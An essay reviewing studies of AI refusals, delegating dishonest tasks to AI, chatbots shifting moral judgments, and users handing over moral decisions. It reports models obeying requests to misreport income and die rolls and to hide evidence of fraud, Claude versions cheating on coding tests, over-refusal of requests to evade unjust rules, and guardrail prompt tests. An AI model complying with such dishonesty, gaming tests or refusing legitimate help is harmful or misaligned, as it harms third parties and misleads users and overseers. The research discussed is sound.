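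Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could recruit people with real but morally doubtful requests and randomly give each person a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an answer with a warning or a plain answer. Some weeks later, they could present everyone with a similar temptation and no assistant, as Freedman did with his toy robot, and ask them to explain their choices. If the people given a flat refusal behaved worse than those given a plain answer, that would be evidence of crowding out. If they behaved just as well but gave poorer reasons, the refusal would have harmed their judgment.

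## Delegating a dishonest task to an AI that may decline it

So far, the father has asked an assistant how to spy on his daughter and would have done the spying himself. But AI agents can now carry out whole tasks, so he could tell one to keep her safe online and let it decide how. If it read her messages, he could say he never asked it to.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. Most of the evidence comes from a standard honesty test in which people watch a die roll, report the number and earn one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the numbers themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

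| Who reported | What the person had to do | Fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enter each number | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | State what it should report for each number from one to six | about 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose a set of past reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

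In the first experiment, 597 people had no choice about whether to delegate. In the second, most of the 801 participants could choose to report for themselves instead. About half of those given the choice delegated, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as people who had been forced to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to state that a one should be reported as a six, whereas someone who uses the dial can ask for profit without spelling out the lie. But even explicit rules led to more cheating than reporting in person, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation itself may make cheating easier.

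Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so random choices would have looked honest 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent observed. But people weren't choosing at random. In a later experiment with the same dial, 31 percent chose the most dishonest setting, more than twice what chance would produce. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls.

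This is a problem for guardrails, because an AI can decline only what it recognises as dishonest, and the instruction that made cheating most common also gives the AI the least to object to. An agent could ask the father whether keeping his daughter safe includes reading her messages. He would then have to say explicitly whether he wants that, much as the people who wrote out their rules had to be explicit.

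### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. They said about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

Some participants' instructions were blunt, and others left room for denial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant in a later tax experiment who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." A participant in the die-roll experiment told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

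The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the person who wrote the instructions wanted, so declining to cheat cost them money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 93 percent.

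The tax experiment was closer to real life. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35 percent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. They could again instruct a person or a machine. This time people wanted slightly more cheating from the machine, intending it to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for a human agent.

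Köbis and colleagues report that human agents told to declare no income obeyed 26 percent of the time, while GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent of the time. Both declared the full income in 35 percent of cases. People declared part of the income in 39 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 4 percent. So in this game people compromised more often than GPT-4 but were no more likely to refuse outright. They may have been reluctant to comply fully, or less sure what the writer of the instruction wanted.

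### Adding a guardrail

Köbis and colleagues then gave the fully dishonest instructions to four models and tried to stop them from complying. Without an added guardrail, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of the die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

The researchers tested three messages to the model: that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's instruction.

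The outright ban worked best, but only when it came after the user's words. In that position, it cut the odds of compliance to 0.008 times their previous level, so a model that had complied 98 percent of the time would comply roughly 28 percent of the time. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six versions, but the three newer models kept cheating most of the time under every version except this one.

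In the tax game, the same kind of ban cut the odds of compliance to 0.06 of their former level, which would lower a model's compliance rate from 61 percent to about 9 percent. The other messages also worked better there when they came after the user's instruction, except on Llama. In the system prompt, the message that misreporting income is dishonest had no reliable effect.

The best guardrail is a ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the user's request. It is also the least practical, since someone who wants to cheat won't add it. A developer could add it automatically, but would have to foresee that kind of cheating.

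### Newer models

Those four models date from June 2023 to December 2024 and are long out of date. More recent tests show large differences between developers. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports how often AI agents that operate a phone refused harmful tasks. When the agents judged a task at its first step, GPT-5.4 refused 41.7 percent of online fraud tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 1.4 percent. Agents refused more often when they carried out the whole task, but several open models never refused.

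In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told models to protect a company by hiding evidence of fraud and violence. Gemini 2.5 did so eight times out of ten, Gemini 3 Pro nine times out of ten, GLM 4.7 every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking half the time.

Training can apparently remove some kinds of cheating quickly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7 percent, and the next three Claude versions never cheated. But no user had asked these models to cheat, and a model that doesn't cheat on its own might still do so on request. None of these tests repeats the die-roll or tax experiment, so they don't show how much the gap between human and machine agents has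 narrowed.

### Did the guardrail change what people wanted?

Köbis and colleagues added their guardrails to instructions that people had already written. The machine's reports became more honest, but the people who wanted it to cheat had no chance to respond. The experiment therefore shows that a guardrail can prevent dishonest acts, but it didn't test whether guardrails make people more or less honest.

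Their other results allow a guess, because a refusal leaves the task with the user, and 95 percent of people who reported for themselves were honest. If delegation makes cheating easier by putting distance between a person and the lie, a refusal removes that distance, and some people who would have let a machine cheat for them may be unwilling to do it themselves. This would improve their behaviour without improving their motives. But the people in the 95 percent had not asked a machine to cheat and been refused. Someone who has already decided to cheat, or who resents the refusal, may behave differently.

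*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of what people want. The researchers gave 788 people the dial from the die-roll experiment, but for half of them changed its labels from "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". With the new labels, the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56 on a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (fully dishonest). The share who chose full honesty rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who chose maximum cheating fell from 31 to 20 percent.

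Engelmann and colleagues also let half the participants preview what the program would report at each setting of the dial. That half tried more settings than the others, 7.5 on average compared with 2.8, but asked for just as much cheating. So people seem to use the dial dishonestly because they mind calling it cheating, rather than because they are unsure what the dial does.

The new labels worked as an ethical nudge, but nobody checked whether the people who saw them were more honest in a later task. These people may also have inferred from the word "cheating" what the researchers disapproved of, which would change what they asked for without changing how much they cared about honesty.

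Moral advice may be easier to ignore than a label attached to the choice itself. In an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and others, advice that promoted honesty did not make people more honest, whether an AI or a person had written it. Telling people about the algorithm made no difference either.

Secrecy about a machine's rules may make people less honest. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people reported die rolls to a human or a machine that might check them. When they knew the rules for checking, the average report was similar for both, at 3.06 to the human and 3.17 to the machine. When they did not know the rules, the average was 4.16 to the machine but only 3.21 to the human. If guardrails work the same way, a developer that hides its rules could encourage users to attempt dishonest requests. But the checkers in this study only verified reports and did not refuse requests.

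Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* tested for crowding out among people dealing with a language model that acted for someone else. They treated the model about as generously when that person had chosen to delegate to it as when it had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of generosity). Neither study involved an AI that declined a task.

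### Is a machine's help taken as permission?

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis says that AI sometimes doesn't just help people cheat but "helps you feel okay about it". This is his opinion about his results, not a finding. He and his colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings but found no clear pattern.

Participants who wrote instructions had first watched videos of the machine following honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest orders. They knew it would cheat for them, and about three quarters still asked for honesty. But everyone saw these videos, so the experiment cannot show whether the videos encouraged cheating. A direct test would show some people a machine that complies and others a machine that declines, and compare what the two groups ask for and how wrong they think cheating is.

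How much a user should read into an AI's help depends on what else it helps with. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked 18 versions of various models to help people get round rules, some of which deserved to be enforced and some of which were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Grok-4 helped with 58 percent of the requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests to evade good ones. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that breaking a rule is justified. If Grok-4 agrees to help, that chance should rise only to

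0.58 / (0.58 + 0.335) = 63 percent

So its help is a poor reason to feel entitled.

The GPT-5.4 models, by contrast, helped with no more than 10.8 percent of the requests to evade bad rules, so their refusal is weak evidence that a request is wrong. Across all the models, more than half of the replies about bad rules discussed why the rule might not deserve to be obeyed, yet most were still refusals. A user who learns ethics from such refusals could come to think that every rule deserves to be obeyed.

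Some people also want a machine that will cheat. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If this preference is typical, an AI that always declines to cheat may struggle to find users.

### Why anyone would choose an AI that cannot cheat

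A constraint can be worth having if other people can see it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Two strangers meet once, and each either cooperates, for instance by delivering goods as promised, or defects. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the other earns S = 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting earns more whatever the other person does.

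Selfish people care only about what they earn, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation itself, which is worth an extra b = 3 to them. That brings its total value to 6, more than the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperative partner. But they don't want to be the only one who cooperates, and they can't tell who is selfish.

Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks that the other person will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 6q to her, and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above one half. In general the threshold is

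κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

which here is 1/(3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 0.5. If fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1. Plenty of people may be willing to cooperate, but nobody sees it.

Now suppose everyone chooses between two AI agents, one that can only cooperate and one that can cooperate or cheat. Each person sees which agent the other chose before acting. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with the constrained agent will cooperate without needing to know whether he is a good person, because she knows his agent can't cheat her.

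The constrained AI is risky because a selfish opponent will take advantage of it. If nobody else uses it, a conditional cooperator who adopts it has an expected payoff of 6 times the share of conditional cooperators in the population, compared with a certain payoff of 1 if she keeps her options open. Adopting it is therefore worthwhile once that share exceeds 1/6, well below the one half needed without AI. Not all conditional cooperators adopt it, because those who keep the unconstrained AI can still cooperate when they meet someone who uses the constrained one.

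### How success removes the demand

Selfish people never choose the constrained AI. They earn 5 each time they meet one of its users, instead of the 1 they would get if everyone defected. Conditional cooperators earn 3 when they cooperate with each other, but those with the constrained AI earn nothing when they meet a selfish person.

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how a population changes when it starts with 40 percent conditional cooperators.

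| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, both types earn more with the constrained AI than the 1 they would earn without it. But selfish people gain more, so their numbers grow. As conditional cooperators become rarer, a user of the constrained AI is more likely to meet someone who exploits her, and fewer people think the risk is worth it. Once conditional cooperators fall to one in six, nobody uses the constrained AI, everyone defects again and both types earn the same, so the decline stops.

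Without the AI, the population would have stayed at 40 percent conditional cooperators, because neither type has an advantage when everyone defects. The AI led the conditional cooperators to cooperate for a while, which put them at a disadvantage.

Ao and Wu discuss an earlier argument by Dan Hendrycks that constrained AI would lose out because unconstrained AI can do more. In their model, people want the constrained AI because it can do less, and it disappears because of how its use changes the population.

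### Hidden constraints, leaks and walking away

Ao and Wu test the result by relaxing three assumptions. In the first variation, people only sometimes see which AI the other person uses. The constraint then brings them less cooperation for the same risk, so they give it up sooner, which reduces both the good and the damage it does. If they can see which AI the other person uses 80 percent of the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators have fallen to about 21 percent of the population instead of 16.7 percent.

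A leaky constraint, where the AI occasionally lets its user defect, has the opposite effect. The user keeps most of the trust the AI earns her and sometimes gets to cheat as well, so the AI stays attractive for longer and conditional cooperators decline further. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, they fall to about 15.5 percent. This result holds only for small leaks, since an AI that often let its users cheat would no longer reassure anyone.

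The third variation lets people refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI he uses. This can solve the problem. If everyone with a constrained AI turns away everyone without one, selfish people have to adopt one too, and both types earn 3. But other outcomes remain possible in which selfish people still earn more, and the model doesn't predict which outcome a real population would reach.

### Does the model describe real people?

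Conditional cooperators in this model value cooperation as much at the end as at the beginning, but there are fewer of them. Ao and Wu say explicitly that they are describing selection across a population, not the erosion of anyone's preferences. Their result is therefore not a case of crowding out, although a survey of the population before and after would find the same fall in moral motivation that crowding out would produce.

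The result depends on the assumption that the types who earn more money spread. In the 40 percent case, conditional cooperators earn less than selfish people, but their outcome is worth more to them (2.4, compared with 2.12 for selfish people) when the value they place on cooperating is included. If people imitated those who seemed most satisfied with their lives instead of the richest, selection could favour the cooperators. Parents, schools and religions also pass on values for reasons other than profit.

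The constrained AI is also badly designed for a world with cheats in it, because it must cooperate even with someone who is plainly free to exploit it. Ao and Wu cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can sustain cooperation, even in a single meeting, by reading each other before they act. An AI that cooperated only with others under the same constraint would give selfish people much less to exploit. Reputation would help too, but the model has none because strangers meet at random and only once.

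Selfish people also need an unconstrained AI to switch to. If every capable AI had the same limits, they would have to cheat without an AI's help, and the die-roll results suggest that many people find that harder.

Most refusals don't involve this bargain. The father's daughter doesn't check which assistant he uses before deciding how to treat him, so an assistant that won't help him spy gives him no way to earn her trust and gives others no new way to exploit him. The model fits AI agents that trade or negotiate for their users much better. Ao and Wu offer no data on how people choose between such agents.

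## Chatbots that argue about right and wrong

Refusals limit what people can do with an assistant. Chatbots can also try to change what people think is right, and experiments suggest that they often succeed, though it is less clear that this improves anyone's moral judgment.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from rules, such as never deliberately sacrificing an innocent person (deontology). The other argued from outcomes, favouring whatever did the most good overall (utilitarianism). The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, usually for two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

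### Separating two moral inclinations

The simplest way to score such dilemmas is to count how often someone approves of harming one person to save several. But a person might approve because she cares a lot about outcomes or because she doesn't much mind harming people. Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to tell these two reasons apart.

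It needs two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the 20, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so rules and outcomes both count against it. The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, respect for rules leads her to reject the harm with probability D. Otherwise she accepts it. So

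share of harms rejected when rules and outcomes agree = U + (1 − U)D

share of harms rejected when they conflict = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten harms when rules and outcomes agree and six of the ten when they conflict. Then U, her concern for outcomes, is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D, her respect for rules, is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. After talking to the outcome-based chatbot, she still rejects nine in the first set but only three in the second, so U is 0.6 and D is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. By this method, her concern for outcomes has doubled and her respect for rules has fallen only slightly. Someone who simply counted her rejections in the second set would conclude that her respect for rules had halved.

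The table gives the average scores on a standardised scale, where zero is roughly the overall average.

| Inclination and chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for rules, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Respect for rules, outcome-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Concern for outcomes, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Concern for outcomes, outcome-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

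Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in respect for rules and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but participants were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, so practice with the dilemmas cannot explain the differences between the groups.

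Process dissociation uses only people's verdicts, though, so someone who copied the chatbot's answers would get the same score as someone who had thought hard about its arguments.

### From dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on respect for rules and 0.75 lower on concern for outcomes than those who judged alone. The outcome-based chatbot raised concern for outcomes by 0.67 standard deviations.

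Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot increased people's respect for rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and less inclined to agree with ten of them. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by an estimated 0.52 points for free choice on abortion and 0.22 points for a ban on most private gun ownership. The outcome-based chatbot had no reliable effect of this kind.

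These estimates are the chatbot's effect on respect for rules multiplied by the strength of the link between respect for rules and opposition to a policy. Only the first number comes from a randomised comparison. People who respect rules may oppose a policy for other reasons, such as their religion, so the estimates don't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's political views.

The policies also had little in common. They included torturing terrorists, legalising prostitution, compulsory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. Someone who applied moral rules carefully would probably object to some much more than others. Lyu and colleagues suggest that respect for rules made people wary of endorsing any change that might be wrong. If so, the chatbot made people more cautious, but not necessarily better at moral reasoning.

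### Five minutes of persuasion

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, studied chatbot conversations about more ordinary misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, and talked to a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 for four of the acts, and chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, for the other four.

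| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The table covers only the 26 people, out of the 47 who answered the follow-up, who had given a rating that the chatbot tried to raise. Among all 47, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

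The design makes the lasting effect hard to separate from regression to the mean. Unusually high and low ratings are partly due to chance, so when the same person rates again, the high ones tend to fall and the low ones tend to rise. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have tended to move anyway. The steady average for the other four acts doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings may have offset rises in low ones.

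Teng and colleagues therefore split those four acts by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. Neither group of ratings changed reliably right after the conversation, so the immediate effect of persuasion looks real. By the follow-up, though, the high ratings had fallen significantly without any persuasion. The researchers argue that the effect lasted, since the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed low. But suppose persuasion lowered a rating from 7.5 to 7.0 right away and it stayed there, while a rating without persuasion drifted from 7.5 to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The two ratings would then be the same, and the chatbot would have had no lasting effect. Testing whether the effect lasted requires comparing the first ratings with the last, but the researchers' check compares only the last two.

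People also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small and had disappeared two weeks later. Punishment is a separate judgment, and the chatbot had not argued about it, but one might expect someone who has really come to see an act as less wrong to want a milder punishment.

### Did people notice?

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the persuasion. Their evidence is that people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats. The researchers would have learned more by asking people whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

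An experiment from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, gives better evidence that people underestimate this kind of influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They showed people one of its answers before asking them to judge a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one.

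The advice changed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have judged the same without it. The judgments participants said they would have made without the advice still mostly leaned towards it. The results cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it, so they may exaggerate the effect on people who pay less attention.

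A later survey of Japanese adults, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), added a comparison group that received no advice. Advice changed participants' views on diverting the trolley with a switch, but it had no reliable effect on whether they thought it right to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. This is perhaps because pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

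### Do the reasons matter?

If people respond to a chatbot's arguments, a verdict without one should influence them less. In 2023, Krügel's team gave 1,269 people advice on the bridge dilemma, with or without an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the advice influenced people's judgments in both cases.

| Share who thought pushing was right | ChatGPT advised pushing | ChatGPT advised against |
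|---|---|---|
| Advice with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Advice alone | 77% | 23% |

Adding an argument to the advice made no reliable difference to people's judgments, although those who followed the advice found it more plausible when it included an argument. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and justify it afterwards.

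Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Before answering, some people heard an AI's verdict, some heard its verdict with a sentence or two of justification, and some joined a video call in which six actors all gave the same answer. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the AI or the actors gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

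People conformed considerably more to the AI when it gave reasons (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations), and about as much as they did to the actors. But people often agreed with the actors only out loud. They also wrote their answers down privately, and 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones in the group with the actors, compared with 2.6 percent in the group with the AI that gave reasons.

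Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. That is plausible, but people may simply have felt no need to hide their opinions from a machine. Participants also wrote their answers immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long any change lasted. It is unclear from the paper which answers the conformity score compares participants' answers with.

The two results may conflict because the advice differed. Thoughtful people defend both answers to the bridge dilemma, so either one sounds reasonable even without reasons. Venerina and colleagues' AI kept giving answers that most people would reject, so without reasons it could easily seem faulty. Some participants did say in interviews that it needed more training. Reasons may matter most when a verdict is surprising, as a refusal often is to the user.

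### What a lasting change shows

Three explanations fit the two-week effect. Lyu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. People may instead have adopted the chatbot's verdicts without working them out, which philosophers call moral deference. Or they may have remembered an argument about a particular dilemma without learning to use it elsewhere. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

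| Later test | Internalised reasoning | Deference | Memory of an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dilemma | The new verdict | The new verdict | The new verdict |
| An unfamiliar dilemma | Applies the principle | Judges as before | Applies it only to a similar case |
| A request for reasons | Gives reasons that fit the case | Has few, or cites the chatbot | Repeats what the chatbot wrote |
| A strong objection | Answers it or reconsiders | Wants to ask the chatbot | Has no reply |

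Both two-week follow-ups reused the earlier dilemmas, and all three explanations predict the same result for those. Lyu and colleagues' policy questions were new, but people answered them straight after the discussions and didn't have to give reasons.

Suppose a chatbot persuades the father not to read his daughter's messages secretly. A month later, his brother suggests hiding a tracker in her school bag. If the father has internalised the reasoning, he should see that her privacy matters here too, and be able to say how serious a danger would have to be to override it. If he only remembers that the chatbot was against reading messages, he may well buy the tracker.

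Researchers could also give some people a good argument and others a bad one for the same verdict. If the bad argument persuaded just as many people, that would suggest they weren't weighing the argument. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots were about equally successful at persuading people in opposite directions, which hints at this. Both groups may have come to understand one side better, but they cannot both have moved closer to the right answer where the chatbots disagreed.

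### Chatbots that only ask questions

Some philosophers want AI to improve people's reasoning without telling them what to conclude. Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposes SocrAI, a chatbot modelled on Socrates that would keep questioning users about their moral beliefs. *Rage against the authority machines* describes how such an adviser would supply relevant facts and help users notice vague concepts, contradictions and biases. It would not promote a preset list of values.

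Questions can still steer people, though, and Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot relied heavily on them. It was described in its instructions as a neutral coach, but was instructed to ask about lasting harm to get a stricter rating and about motives and pressure to get a more lenient one. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was steering.

The most encouraging evidence is about logic rather than ethics. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted flawed statements more accurately when an AI asked them questions than when it explained the answer. But people had the AI's questions to help them, so the experiment doesn't show that they reasoned better without that help.

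Favero and colleagues had 65 secondary-school pupils revise argumentative essays with either a Socratic chatbot or an ordinary educational one. The Socratic chatbot led to more discussion of ideas (56 percent of the dialogue, compared with 44 percent). Across both groups, about 40 percent of pupils improved their essay scores, and those who turned the ideas they had discussed into revisions tended to gain more. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 students use ChatGPT as a Socratic thinking partner for a semester, but their scores on a standard critical-thinking test did not change. The students most often used it to check answers they already had. With so few students and no comparison group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

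Moral discussions can also improve without improving people's judgment. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 students discuss in groups of three whether a self-driving car should put its passengers or pedestrians first. In some groups, one member was secretly an AI. When the AI was supportive, students gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged exceptions more often than in all-human groups. When it was contrarian, students raised a slightly wider range of moral concerns. Their final decisions rarely changed, and the justifications they wrote afterwards were hardly more complex. The AIs also expressed opinions, so the study doesn't show what effect questions alone would have.

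Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, tested a chatbot that gave no advice. Half of their 128 participants, who were all facing a major life decision, talked to this chatbot, which tracked what they had overlooked and asked about it. Their language combined facts, feelings and experience more than the language of people who talked to a simpler chatbot. But the researchers measured this by counting types of words, and someone can mention feelings and facts in the same paragraph without weighing them well.

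*Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, an article on medical education, warns of a "mimicry trap", in which people mistake fluent Socratic questions for good teaching. Tests of knowledge can mislead in a similar way, because knowing what a philosopher thought doesn't make someone good at deciding what to do. *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* reports that people who learned moral ideas from a chatbot scored 6.60 on a quiz, compared with 6.55 for people who read a text and 5.10 for a control group. None of these studies gave people a new moral problem weeks later and checked whether they reasoned about it better on their own.

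Designers can at least discourage users from deferring to chatbots. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), groups discussed ethics with AI agents that played undergraduates rather than experts, and participants could challenge the agents in a separate phase of the discussion. Participants said they wanted to learn how the agents reasoned, not just collect their ideas.

### A discussion and a lecture

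The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and nearly all the moral questions were about other people's conduct. They lost nothing by changing their minds. In most of the studies they could also object and get a reply. The father has asked only for instructions. If a refusal includes a moral paragraph, he gets criticism he didn't ask for, about a plan he cares about, which can provoke reactance.

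A short explanation might still influence him, since a sentence or two was enough in Venerina and colleagues' experiment. But a refusal gives him little reason to think about the explanation, because he gets the same answer whether he agrees or not. If he expects the right reply to get him the instructions, he also has a motive to pretend to agree.

Some users and clinicians suggested that the assistant ask the father what has worried him. The question is only a politer lecture unless his answer can change what the assistant does. If he says a stranger is pressing his daughter to meet, the assistant might help him check her messages, or help him decide whether to tell her first.

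## Users who want a verdict and assistants that agree

Researchers arranged for people in the persuasion experiments to hear a chatbot's moral opinion, but in everyday use many people ask for one. Before asking how to read his daughter's messages, the father might ask an assistant whether it would be wrong to read them. If the assistant gives him a verdict, he may stop thinking about the question, and if it just agrees with what he seems to want, he may become surer of a bad plan.

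### Handing over moral judgments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of reliance in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. If Claude tells the father, without evidence, that his daughter is hiding something dangerous, it could distort his beliefs. If it says that her safety matters more than her privacy, and he simply accepts this, it could distort his value judgments. If it writes an angry message to her and he sends it unchanged, it could distort his actions.

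A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation makes such a distortion possible, whether or not it occurs. Doctors have this kind of potential over their patients, and most do no harm with it.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on values counted as mild, regularly asking it to settle what is right as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgment (for example, "I only trust your ethical guidance") as severe. Over 95 percent of the ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but that is not a demanding test with only four levels.

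In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort users' value judgments. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of distortion.

Most of the risk was in conversations about personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, the most common topic.

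The severe cases were often long, ranging from 15 to more than 200 exchanges. In conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and some users ended relationships as a result. In other disputes, it assigned each side a percentage of the blame. Users almost always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answers. These descriptions come from summaries that Claude wrote to protect users' privacy, which Sharma and colleagues admit did not always match the conversations perfectly.

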